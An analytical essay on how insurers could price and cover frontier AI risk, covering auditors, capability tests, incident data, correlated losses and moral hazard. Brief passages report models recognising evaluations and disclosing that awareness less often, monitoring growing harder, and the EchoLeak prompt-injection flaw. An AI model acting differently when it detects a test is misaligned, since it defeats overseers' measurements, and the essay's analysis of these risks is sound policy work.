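Several proposals for AI would also let the developer pay its auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organisations, private bodies that would audit how a developer manages risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. Fortune (2026) published an argument for the federal bill based on an analogy with aircraft makers and drug companies, which do not have the final say on whether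 their own products are safe.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose the organisations that certify them. This conflict of interest would probably be worse than in shipping because there are so few frontier developers. If a verifier divided its work equally among five of them, losing one would cost it a fifth of its revenue. Tech Policy Press reports that many of today's AI assessors are small and vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

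LawAI would prefer compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by getting it wrong. American Nuclear Insurers' inspectors already work for the company that pays the claims. But an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so under a $300 million policy it loses the same amount whether the total damage is $400 million or $40 billion. A developer that doesn't need the policy may also refuse to give inspectors access to its models and internal records.

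*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* suggests a cheaper option, which is to ask customers for evidence of testing, monitoring and incident response plans. Cyber insurers already use long questionnaires, but these have done little to control risk. Written answers may be enough for a shop with a chatbot, but for a frontier developer they would leave the insurer dependent on the company's own account. An employee of the specialist insurer AIUC, writing for LawAI, also says that outside verification could become a box-ticking exercise.

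### What a capability test tells an underwriter

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that existing AI tests do not measure what insurers need to know. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, said that tests measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers care how it fails, how often, and whether a failure could affect many customers at once (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) gives examples from Gallagher Re's report. Leading models score about 95% on one science test and 98% on one programming test, so the scores barely distinguish between them. Developers also increasingly train models on test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

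A capability test can still help an insurer estimate one step in the chain of causes leading to a loss. If a model cannot write a working attack on a hospital's computers, the insurer can lower its estimate of the probability of scenarios that require the model to write one. The insurer still does not know how many people will try to use a model that can write such an attack, or how often the safeguards will stop them.

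Tests of safeguards come closer to measuring a loss rate, but the scale of use makes even good results hard to interpret. If a model passes 1,000 realistic tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, by the same calculation as before. With ten million uses a day, there could still be up to 30,000 failures. Most would cost nothing, so the insurer would also need to know which failures lead to claims.

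Restricted models are also hard to price. Pocock treats Anthropic's limited release of Mythos as a new category of distribution, alongside open and proprietary models. He told Reinsurance News, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re wants wider access for independent evaluators. Without it, the firm expects insurers to charge more or narrow their cover because of the uncertainty.

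This argument leaves out a benefit of restricting access, which is that a small group of vetted users gives an insurer less exposure than a public release. The insurer could also ask who those users are. Charging more only because outsiders could not test the model would penalise the developer for taking a precaution. Giving evaluators access would solve this problem without a wider release. Testing need not be expensive. Gallagher Re notes that one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000 to run.

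Test results also become less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AI Security Institute testing, Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator therefore cannot solve the problem by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test.

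Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but only 0.1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests and behaves in the rest as it does in real use, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.28%, little more than a quarter of the true figure. An insurer could correct for this if it knew how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, but developers have published little about that. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

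Insurers could rely more on monitoring a model in use, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Even an accurate test soon goes out of date. A ship's class certificate normally lasts five years, with yearly surveys in between, but Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 and had produced Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 by mid-November. The same model can also become riskier when the developer gives it new tools or loosens its safeguards. In a contribution to the Geneva Association report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine says that such changes make it difficult to decide when to underwrite a model. An insurer could require a new test before each major release, but the developer would then have to accept that a model it wanted to launch might not be covered.

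### Incident reports and audits as underwriting data

The three state laws on frontier developers are starting to create records that insurers could use. California gives large developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, New York will allow 72 hours starting in January 2027, and Illinois's annual outside audits begin in 2028. The incident reports go to state officials, so insurers will learn only what the states or the developers choose to share.

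To turn a count of incidents into a rate, insurers would need to know how much people used each model. Ten reports from a developer with a billion users may indicate less danger than two from a developer with a million. The count also depends on how hard a company looks for problems, since one that looks harder will find more. Insurers would also need to know what the harm cost and who paid. The most serious incidents will be too rare to support a price on their own.

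Data on near misses could be more useful. CSIS proposes an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the system that lets pilots and others in aviation report safety problems confidentially. Suppose the database recorded ten serious near misses over the same 25 developer-years, and experts gave each a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes would be 0.1, or 0.4% per developer-year, for an expected annual loss of $8 million on a $2 billion limit. If the experts put the chance at 10%, the expected loss would be $80 million. A range of $8 million to $80 million is much narrower than one of near zero to $226 million, but the price would still depend on the experts' estimates of how likely each incident was to become a catastrophe. A database would also do little to limit the maximum loss, one of the criteria the Geneva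 Association rated worst.

Insurers also cannot see what developers do, a gap that audits address. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, complains in an opinion article that the three states' transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework" (Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*). That criticism is too broad for Illinois, where outside auditors will eventually check developers' work. Fathom argues that verifiers should test the products, as crash tests do for cars, as well as check whether developers kept their promises.

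Unlike a product test, an audit of a developer's procedures may stay useful to an underwriter after a new release, because the developer can replace a model without changing how it reviews its models. An insurer could use audits to put careful developers in a better risk class than careless ones, but it would still have to guess the right premium for each class.

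## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

An insurer that charged every AI customer the right premium could still go bankrupt if one fault made a large share of them claim in the same year. Insurers can pay large claims out of small premiums because most policyholders have no loss in a normal year. Pooling risk this way works well for house fires in different towns, but much less well for thousands of businesses that rely on the same AI model.

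### What correlation does to a pool of policies

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects 100 claims and a total cost of $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, is

nσ√((1−ρ)/n + ρ)

Here *n* is the number of policies, σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, and ρ is the correlation between the losses on any two policies. ρ is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if every policy has a loss whenever one does. For a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, σ is $1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99,500.

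If losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $10 million, a tenth of the expected cost. A correlation of only 0.05 between policies raises it to about $223 million, more than twice the expected cost. Selling more policies shrinks the (1−ρ)/n term in the variance of the average loss but leaves the ρ term unchanged, so an insurer can't eliminate a shared risk by selling more policies. At a correlation of 0.05, the total cost of the 10,000 policies varies as much, relative to its expected value, as the total cost of 20 independent ones.

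An insurer must hold capital to pay claims in bad years, and its investors expect a return on that capital. The prices in the table are for a hypothetical insurer that holds capital equal to three standard deviations of its total claims, in addition to the money for expected claims, and whose investors want 10% a year. The prices cover expected claims and this return, but not expenses.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of total | Equivalent number of independent policies | Capital | Price per policy |
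|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $10 million | 10,000 | $30 million | $10,300 |
| 0.01 | $100 million | 99 | $300 million | $13,000 |
| 0.05 | $223 million | 20 | $668 million | $16,700 |
| 0.20 | $445 million | 5 | $1.3 billion | $23,400 |

Even this much capital may be too little, because shared losses tend to produce many quiet years and a rare disastrous one. Suppose that in one year out of 100 a common failure makes 23% of policyholders claim, and that about 0.8% claim in each of the other years. The average is still about 1% and the correlation is still 0.05. The insurer pays about $78 million in a quiet year and $2.3 billion in the bad year, roughly three times its expected claims and capital combined. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without a bad year, and would look very profitable throughout.

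### How one model could cause thousands of claims

Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that dependence on a few models was the only new insurability problem among the threats. None of the products publicly offered cover for losses that one provider's failure causes for many policyholders at once.

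The simplest cause of simultaneous losses is a flaw in a model that many policyholders use. A developer might release an update that makes its model worse at one kind of task, such as reading drug doses, and every customer that uses the model for that task would be exposed on the same day. The claims could fall on hospitals' malpractice policies, software suppliers' errors and omissions policies and the developer's own liability policy.

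A single attack method could also hit many policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a reported vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions take effect without the user clicking on anything. According to CSIS, Gallagher Re found that the time from a software vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Attackers also have less need to choose their targets. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, points out that the cost of paying a team used to limit how many ransomware attacks were worthwhile. If AI agents do the work, criminals can attack many small businesses at once.

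A court ruling can cause losses at many companies at once, even if they use different models. If a court held the supplier of an AI hiring tool liable for discrimination by employers who used it, lawyers could bring the same claim against every similar supplier. The ruling might also create liability for past conduct. Trout gives the example of asbestos, where exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to very costly lawsuits decades later. Insurers still had to pay under many of the policies from those years, so one change in the law could affect many years of cover. Claims-made policies like Testudo's limit this problem.

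### How closely models' errors match

Leung and colleagues describe business use of AI as concentrated among a few providers, but they give no market shares. Even with accurate shares, an insurer could only roughly estimate how many of its own customers depend on the same provider, because a provider with 30% of the market might serve 10% of one insurer's customers and 60% of another's. Many customers also reach a model through a supplier's product and may not know which model it uses.

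Insurance claims from policyholders that use the same AI model can be correlated, but not perfectly. Two hospitals send a model different scans, so most of its everyday mistakes affect different patients at different times. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a test of AI forecasting errors, summarises an earlier argument that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors, which is too strong for insurance claims. CSIS also overstates the problem when it describes a pool exposed to one model as a single large policyholder, which would require a correlation of 1. Even so, raising the correlation from 0.01 to 0.05 more than doubles the standard deviation of the insurer's losses.

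Customers could try to avoid having losses at the same time as one another by choosing different models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research which found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make conflicting predictions about the same person, so customers may be able to diversify somewhat without losing accuracy. Language models seem to offer less diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models choosing wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

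*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more often than independent errors would predict simply because some questions are easier than others. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But suppose both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and each independently gets 60% of the harder half right. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but they now match on 76% of questions.

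An insurer needs capital for claims that arrive together, whatever makes them coincide. The cause does affect the remedy, because if different developers' models fail together on hard cases, spreading customers among developers will reduce the insurer's risk less than it appears to. Spreading them would still help if one developer's service went down or was hacked.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CyberCube put cyber insurers' losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. The outage insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Cyber policies usually pay for an outage only after a waiting period of several hours, and many businesses had recovered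 by then or had low limits for this kind of loss.

The difference between ordinary software and AI is smaller than CSIS suggests. CSIS argues that cyber losses are easier to contain than AI losses because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. That may be true of a breach, but CrowdStrike's update reached its customers almost simultaneously, and CSIS itself uses the resulting outage as a precedent for a shared AI failure.

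The insurance market absorbed the CrowdStrike loss without much trouble. Leung and colleagues accept that a similar result after a major failure at an AI provider would count against their view that model concentration is the main limit on insurability. But an AI failure could be harder to notice. The CrowdStrike crashes were obvious, whereas a model that gave slightly wrong medical advice might stay in use for months, and a waiting period would not reduce the resulting malpractice claims. On the other hand, a developer that hosts its own model can correct it for all customers at once, while CrowdStrike's customers had to repair many machines by hand.

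### Ships trapped together in the Gulf

Marine insurers also faced a shared loss in 2026, and it could grow without another attack. Many war policies have a "blocking and trapping" clause, which treats a ship as lost if it cannot leave an area for a set period. That period is often six to 12 continuous months, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Strait of Hormuz*. For a ship stuck since 28 February, a six-month clause would have allowed a claim by the end of August, and a 12-month clause would allow one at the end of February 2027.

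In March, Benjamin Serra of the rating agency Moody's warned that losses could be substantial if the ships were confined for a year. Insurance Times (2026) reported his remarks and a Lloyd's Market Association estimate that insurers' exposure exceeded $25 billion and might reach $40 billion. Counts of the ships vary with the date and the smallest size included. Risk & Insurance's *Shipping Incidents Drop but Structural Risks Intensify* (2026) gives a peak of more than 1,500 in May. Allianz Commercial's *$125 billion in vessel and cargo value awaits passage* (2026) gives about 1,150 in June. The $125 billion in that title includes cargo, so it is not comparable with the estimates for hulls.

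Actual claims have been much smaller so far. David Osler of Lloyd's List put them at around $2 billion from over 70 claims by early September (LaRocco, 2026, *War Risk Claims Top $2 Billion as Shipping Attacks Spread Beyond Hormuz*). Higher premiums will offset some of that. Underwriters told Osler that claims for total losses could add billions more if the crisis continued.

The trapped ships produce no claims under a clause until its time limit is reached. After that, a single continuing blockade could turn hundreds of ships into total losses within days of each other, regardless of flag or crew quality. Spreading the business among many owners would do little to protect an underwriter.

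A marine underwriter can track its possible losses from ships trapped in the Gulf by their positions and agreed values, and a ship outside the Gulf cannot be trapped there. If it already insures $400 million of hulls in the area, it can refuse the next one. The boundary is less clear for cargo. Intelligent Insurer's *Claims for delays* (2026) reports that one claims firm saw hundreds of cargo claims for the cost of rerouting, some of them presumably for goods that never entered the Gulf. An AI model has no such boundary, since a single insurer may be exposed to it through malpractice, employment, cyber and directors' policies that different departments sell.

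### How much insurers could pay

Marcus Baker of Marsh told S&P Global that global hull capacity was $2.5 billion to $3 billion. That limit applies to the cover for one ship rather than to the combined value of all insured ships. The hulls in and around the Gulf in March were together worth eight to ten times that amount. Insurers can cover so many ships because they don't expect to lose them all at once.

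The whole industry relies on the assumption that only a small share of its coverage will be claimed at once. Trout puts the surplus of American property and casualty insurers, the money they have beyond what they expect to owe, at about $1.1 trillion. He roughly estimates the combined limits of their policies at $30 trillion to $45 trillion. A single event that used up 4% of those limits could exhaust the surplus, which also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car accidents.

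Trout estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of cover from all its policies combined. Frontier developers have bought far less. But a failure that affects many policyholders at once could cost insurers $20 billion without any single large policy. This would happen if 10,000 businesses each had a $5 million limit and one model's failure led to claims averaging 40% of that limit.

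Insurers' losses from a provider's failure cannot exceed the limits of the policies they have sold, although the total harm may be effectively unlimited. Leung and colleagues argue that the maximum loss has no effective limit because the number of users keeps growing. Even with policy limits, the combined amount insured is too large to hold capital against, and most insurers have not worked out how much of it depends on each model.

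Investors outside the insurance industry could provide more money through catastrophe bonds. These investors lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens, and earn a high return if it doesn't. For a hurricane, the trigger can be a measured wind speed. Leung and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for AI. A bond that paid out when a provider's service went down for 24 hours would pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave harmful answers.

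### A cap on exposure to each model

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers with $5 million limits each, and 600 of them depend on the same model. In the worst case, one fault in that model would cost the insurer $3 billion. The insurer could cap its exposure to any one model at $1 billion. Once 200 customers used a model, it would refuse the next customer who depended on it, or cover the business but exclude that model.

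To operate the cap, the insurer would need facts that underwriters can usually find for a ship but rarely for an AI system.

| What the insurer must know | For a sea area | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Ships' reported positions | Every customer's models, including those inside suppliers' products |
| How much is exposed | Agreed values of the ships | Limits under every type of policy that might pay |
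| When exposure changes | The owner's notice before entry | Each change of model or version |
| How much one event could cost | Share of ships that an attack or blockade would affect | Share of customers using the faulty function without an effective check |

Insurers could easily collect some of this information. An application form could ask which models a business uses, and the contracts Dawson describes already require suppliers to get approval before updating an AI system. But the answers on the form would go out of date during the policy year, and the business might not know what its suppliers' suppliers use. The insurer's reinsurer would also need the totals from every insurer it covers, since 20 insurers could each stay below a $1 billion cap and together pass on a large part of $20 billion.

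A sub-limit requires less information, because the insurer does not have to know in advance who uses which model. If the same insurer limited each of its 1,000 policies to $500,000 for losses caused by a fault at an AI provider, it would owe at most $500 million for one fault. But customers would have a tenth of their former cover for such a loss, and would often have to argue with the insurer about whether the fault was the provider's or their own. Leung and colleagues expect such sub-limits, or exclusions for failures at a provider, to appear well before any government scheme.

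Munich Re's aiSure already has some elements of a cap. Each guarantee has its own limit, the premium rises with use, and customers report regularly, so the insurer might notice when several systems begin to underperform. Leung and colleagues infer this from public descriptions of the product and do not claim that it solves the problem for the whole market.

Lloyd's has a method that could help to set a cap. Araullo reports in *Major event response activated as Middle East crisis rattles insurers* that Lloyd's tested syndicates' exposure to the Gulf crisis with its Realistic Disaster Scenarios framework, in which syndicates estimate their losses from a described event. For AI, each syndicate might estimate what it would owe if a widely used model gave dangerous medical advice for a month. The estimates would be rough at first, but making them would show which syndicates could not identify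 their exposed customers.

Even a well-run cap would be poorly suited to stopping a risky release. Insurers would reach it first on the most popular model, which might be the safest. A dangerous new model would have almost no insured users at launch, so every insurer would be well below the cap. Insurers could set a very low cap for a new model and raise it after outside tests. This would slow business use of the model but not its public release.

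### Why insurers exclude the whole technology

An insurer that excludes AI doesn't have to collect any of the information in the table or guess the correlation, which in the earlier example changed the price of an identical policy from $10,300 to $23,400. If its reinsurer has excluded AI, the insurer has an even stronger reason to do the same.

An exclusion for AI losses also takes cover away from customers who are much less exposed to them. Two hospitals might use the same model to read scans, with a radiologist checking every result at one and doctors acting on the model's unchecked output at the other. A fault in the model would probably harm far fewer patients at the first hospital. An insurer that could verify the checks would charge that hospital less, or cover it alone. An insurer that could not verify them would have two policies exposed to the same model, and an exclusion would leave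 both hospitals without cover for its faults.

Insurers have long excluded losses that could strike many policyholders at once. Trout considers it almost certain that AI developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Some AI exclusions are nearly as broad. Leung and colleagues count 39 of the 55 threats they studied as excluded by one W.R. Berkley form, though they worked from public descriptions and did not examine how insurers had settled claims.

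Marine insurers also use blanket exclusions, but they often sell the excluded cover back. LaRocco reports that after the Houthis threatened Saudi shipping, standard liability cover for charterers excluded every vessel with any link to Saudi Arabia. A charterer with such a link could still get cover by paying much more. Underwriters can sell marine cover back because they know the ship's value and can limit the cover to a week.

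Insurers responded more constructively to the year 2000 computer problem, another flaw shared by many businesses. Trout notes that they excluded losses from it and also pressed their customers to repair their systems. They knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and a business could test its software by setting the clock forward. The developer of a frontier model cannot offer an insurer a comparable test for a flaw that nobody has found yet.

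## How insurance changes a developer's incentive to take care

Insurance that pays for a developer's accidents gives the developer less reason to prevent them, a problem insurers call moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by rewarding precautions, just as home insurers charge less for houses with hurricane-resistant roofs. An insured developer may therefore take more or less care than it did before, depending on how much of a loss it would still bear and how much its insurer can check.

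### One safety measure and five developers

Suppose a developer has a 3% chance each year of causing an accident for which it would owe $2 billion. A safety measure that costs $30 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. On average, the measure would prevent $40 million of losses a year (2% of $2 billion), which is more than it costs. A developer that looks only at its own finances may still decline to buy it.

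| Developer | Yearly saving to the developer | After paying $30 million | Buys the measure? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $2 billion | $40 million | $10 million gain | Yes |
| Fully insured at a flat premium | $0 | $30 million loss | No |
| Insured at a flat premium with a $500 million deductible | $10 million | $20 million loss | No |
| Fully insured, with $40 million off the premium once the insurer verifies the measure | $40 million | $10 million gain | Yes |
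| Uninsured, with $1 billion in assets | $20 million | $10 million loss | No |

Without a premium discount, the deductible would have to be at least $1.5 billion to justify the measure. A smaller deductible is enough if the insurer also offers a discount. With a $500 million deductible, the measure cuts the insurer's expected claims by $30 million a year and the developer's expected costs under the deductible by $10 million. If the insurer takes the $30 million off the premium, the developer saves $40 million a year in total, so it buys the measure.

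Large developers' current policies probably create little moral hazard, because they cover so little. If the developer in the example had a policy with no deductible and a $300 million limit, the amount reported for OpenAI, it would still bear $1.7 billion of the loss. The measure would save it $34 million a year, which is still more than the measure costs. Self-insurance also preserves the incentive to take care, provided the company can pay for its losses.

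A developer with $1 billion in assets is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. It loses $1 billion whether the damage is $2 billion or $20 billion, and the victims bear the rest. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that a company has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does beyond the point of bankruptcy. The article proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts would have to award them after smaller accidents, because a company bankrupted by a large one could not pay them.

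A judgment-proof developer also has little reason to buy insurance. Going uninsured costs it an average of $30 million a year, whereas full cover without the safety measure would cost at least $60 million (3% of $2 billion). Buying the measure would lower the premium to $20 million, but the developer would still pay $50 million for the two together. Trout therefore thinks insurance can correct this problem only if the law requires it.

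A company's owners can lose more than its assets. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout discusses, owners also lose their future profits if the company goes bankrupt. If those profits were worth another $500 million, the small developer would break even on the measure. AI start-ups often have valuations far above their assets, so some may have more to lose than their assets alone. But the model also predicts that a company more afraid of running out of money than of a lawsuit will spend even less on safety than its assets alone would imply.

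### When insurers reduce harm on balance

A verified discount only restores the incentive that a solvent, uninsured developer already had. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm on balance only if the insurer corrects an existing distortion in the developer's decisions, and if that correction outweighs the moral hazard the policy creates. Trout's employer, the AI insurer AIUC, would gain if policymakers accepted this argument, though he did the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it.

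Judgment-proofness is the standard example of such a distortion, but Trout does not think it is the main one for the largest developers. In 2025 he considered whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers might cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could and most of the start-ups probably could not, but he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in 2026, more than six times the $20 billion he considered. A disaster large enough to bankrupt such a company would also cause losses far above its insurance coverage.

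Another problem is that competitors can copy the results of safety research. Suppose five developers face the same risk, and a $100 million research project would cut each one's expected losses by $40 million. None of them would pay for the project alone. An insurer that covered all five would avoid $200 million in expected claims, so it might fund the project. Reputation creates a similar problem. Trout compares a major AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which harmed the whole nuclear industry. Each developer benefits when its rivals prevent such an accident, so it would prefer that they pay for prevention.

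Overconfidence can also lead a solvent developer to reject a worthwhile precaution. If the developer in the example believed its annual risk was only 1% and the measure would remove two-thirds of that risk, it would expect to save about $13 million and would turn the measure down. Trout suspects that the company most willing to race ahead is also likely to underestimate the danger most. Managers may also neglect rare accidents because they will probably leave before one happens. At a 3% annual risk, a manager who stays for five years has an 86% chance of seeing no accident. A premium makes the company pay something for the risk every year.

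This correction works only if the insurer estimates the risk better than the developer does. Trout points out that insurers have more practice with rare disasters, and that European rules require them to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year. But the engineers who understand frontier models mostly work for the developers, and insurers have almost no loss data. An insurer that also believed the risk was 1% would repeat the developer's mistake.

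Insurance does less about the race to release new models. Trout accepts that accurate premiums alone would not change it, because each developer would still weigh the same expected loss against the same advantage of being first. He hopes insurers would set a minimum safety standard for all competitors, since an insurer does not care which of its customers wins.

Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders. Customers hurt by a faulty product can stop buying it, which gives the developer a reason to fix it even without an insurer. But an escaped model may damage a computer system whose owner was never a customer and so can't put that pressure on the developer.

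### What an insurer can do besides setting a price

To offer the right discount, an insurer must know how much the measure reduces the risk. Other methods require less precision. The insurer could make the measure a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the developer switched it off. This would change the developer's decision if losing the cover would cost it more than $30 million a year. The insurer could also advise the developer, fund research or ask legislators to require the measure, as American car insurers did with airbags.

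Preventing losses costs the insurer money. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Competition can discourage this work even on large policies. An insurer might spend $5 million learning to test a safeguard, then lose the customer to a rival that copies the test and charges less. Trout cites evidence, including a study of Swiss housing insurance, that insurers with a monopoly invest more in prevention.

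A mutual insurer has a stronger reason to prevent losses because its members own it and keep the savings. The members also understand the business and can put pressure on a careless member. Trout finds that mutuals account for nearly all of the most prominent cases of insurers acting as regulators. Specialist insurers owned by outside investors can also be good at preventing losses, as American Nuclear Insurers is with its engineers and plant inspections. Even critics of regulation by insurance accept that specialists can reduce losses.

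Unlike a shipowners' club, an AI mutual would have only a few members, all competing to build the same technology. This would be a weakness, because each might hesitate to let the others' staff inspect its models.

### What cyber insurers did

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, then require them or offer discounts for them. The market grew, but in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff argue that it did little to make computer systems safer. They expect the same result from AI insurance.

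Their main evidence is how insurers assess customers. Most use long questionnaires, with questions such as whether the company uses encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company can truthfully answer yes even if its encryption is badly set up or some old accounts need only a password. Since insurers learn so little from the answers, most base premiums on revenue and industry. Their customers are therefore like the developer with a flat premium, which would pay $30 million for the safety measure while its insurer kept the $40 million saving.

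An insurer could lose business by making better assessments. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that brokers and clients press insurers not to make the process burdensome, and that many insurers keep using questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. An AI insurer that asked to test a developer's unreleased models might lose the account to one that only sent a questionnaire.

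Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, exposed how little insurers knew. Claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Cyber policies can cover the ransom. A participant in the study *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) described a regular arrangement in which one firm investigated the attack, another negotiated with the criminals and a third handled the payment. Paying may be the cheapest way for one victim to recover, but it also encourages criminals to attack others.

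The same study found that the way insurers handled incidents could prevent anyone from learning from them. It drew on 69 interviews with investigators, insurers, lawyers and others, and on the lists of approved firms that 24 insurers published. A policyholder with a suspected breach calls the insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. The lawyers recommend investigators from the insurer's list and often direct their work. Practices varied, but most participants discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or recommending fixes in writing. When investigators did write a report, some lawyers suggested changes that obscured the cause of the breach.

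The lawyers' approach makes sense for the client. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents, and a report that blames outdated software would help the people suing. Work that a lawyer commissions is more likely to stay confidential. Legal costs were once the largest part of the cost of a breach. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 survey in which the average breach led to $1.07 million in legal spending and $990,000 in spending on detection and investigation.

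The secrecy also deprives insurers of the data they need. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers routinely refuse to give insurers written findings because sharing them could end the legal protection. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which said outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. This article and *Lessons Lost* share three authors and probably many of the same interviews, so they do not independently confirm each other.

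The interviews show what lawyers and insurers do, but not whether insured companies suffer more breaches. Insurers' involvement also has benefits. One participant in Woods and colleagues' workshop said that contracts and prices agreed in advance were a huge help during a crisis, when a victim has no time to negotiate.

### Replies to the cyber comparison

Some cyber insurers now rely less on questionnaires and continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses, partly through partnerships with cloud companies (Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). For AI, Trout proposes frequent red-teaming, in which testers try to make a live system misbehave. This is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Unlike a software flaw, however, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

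Insurers have also agreed on some requirements. Trout names multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for attacks. Riedenstein says insurers' nervousness in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but object that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best. There is even less agreement about which safeguards insurers should require for AI.

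Trout replies that crude pricing can still reduce risk. A premium based on the number of users doesn't reward a developer for the safety measure, but it does rise as the developer deploys a model more widely. In the example, if twice as many users meant twice the risk, the premium would rise from at least $60 million to at least $120 million. The extra $60 million would do little to discourage wider deployment by a company like Anthropic, which earned more than that in a day in the first half of 2026. It might matter more to a start-up with little revenue.

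Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, into a business worth $16.6 billion in the United States. Even if they are right about the market, that would not answer Schwarcz and Wolff, who agree that cyber insurance grew and became a useful way to pay for losses. CSIS notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' controls.

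### Reducing harm and reducing liability

A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping its customer avoid liability for them. Suppose that lawyers who cost $5 million a year could halve the chance that a court would hold the developer responsible for an accident. They would cut the expected cost of claims from $60 million to $30 million, for a net gain of $25 million, compared with $10 million for the safety measure. With the lawyers hired, the safety measure would save only $20 million in claims, less than its $30 million cost, so the insurer would have no financial reason to fund it and the chance of an accident would stay at 3%.

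Spending on lawyers instead of safety is more tempting under a negligence rule, which makes the developer pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Lawyers can win by hiding evidence of carelessness or by arguing that the developer followed industry practice. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If lawyers could then defeat only one claim in ten, they would save the developer $6 million and charge $5 million. The safety measure would still save $36 million and would again be worth buying.

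Strict liability matters even more if a single insurer covers the whole industry. Courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by comparing it with its competitors. Trout warns that such an insurer might avoid research that raised that standard of care, because its other customers could become liable for falling short of it. Under strict liability, a better safeguard would reduce claims without increasing its other customers' liability.

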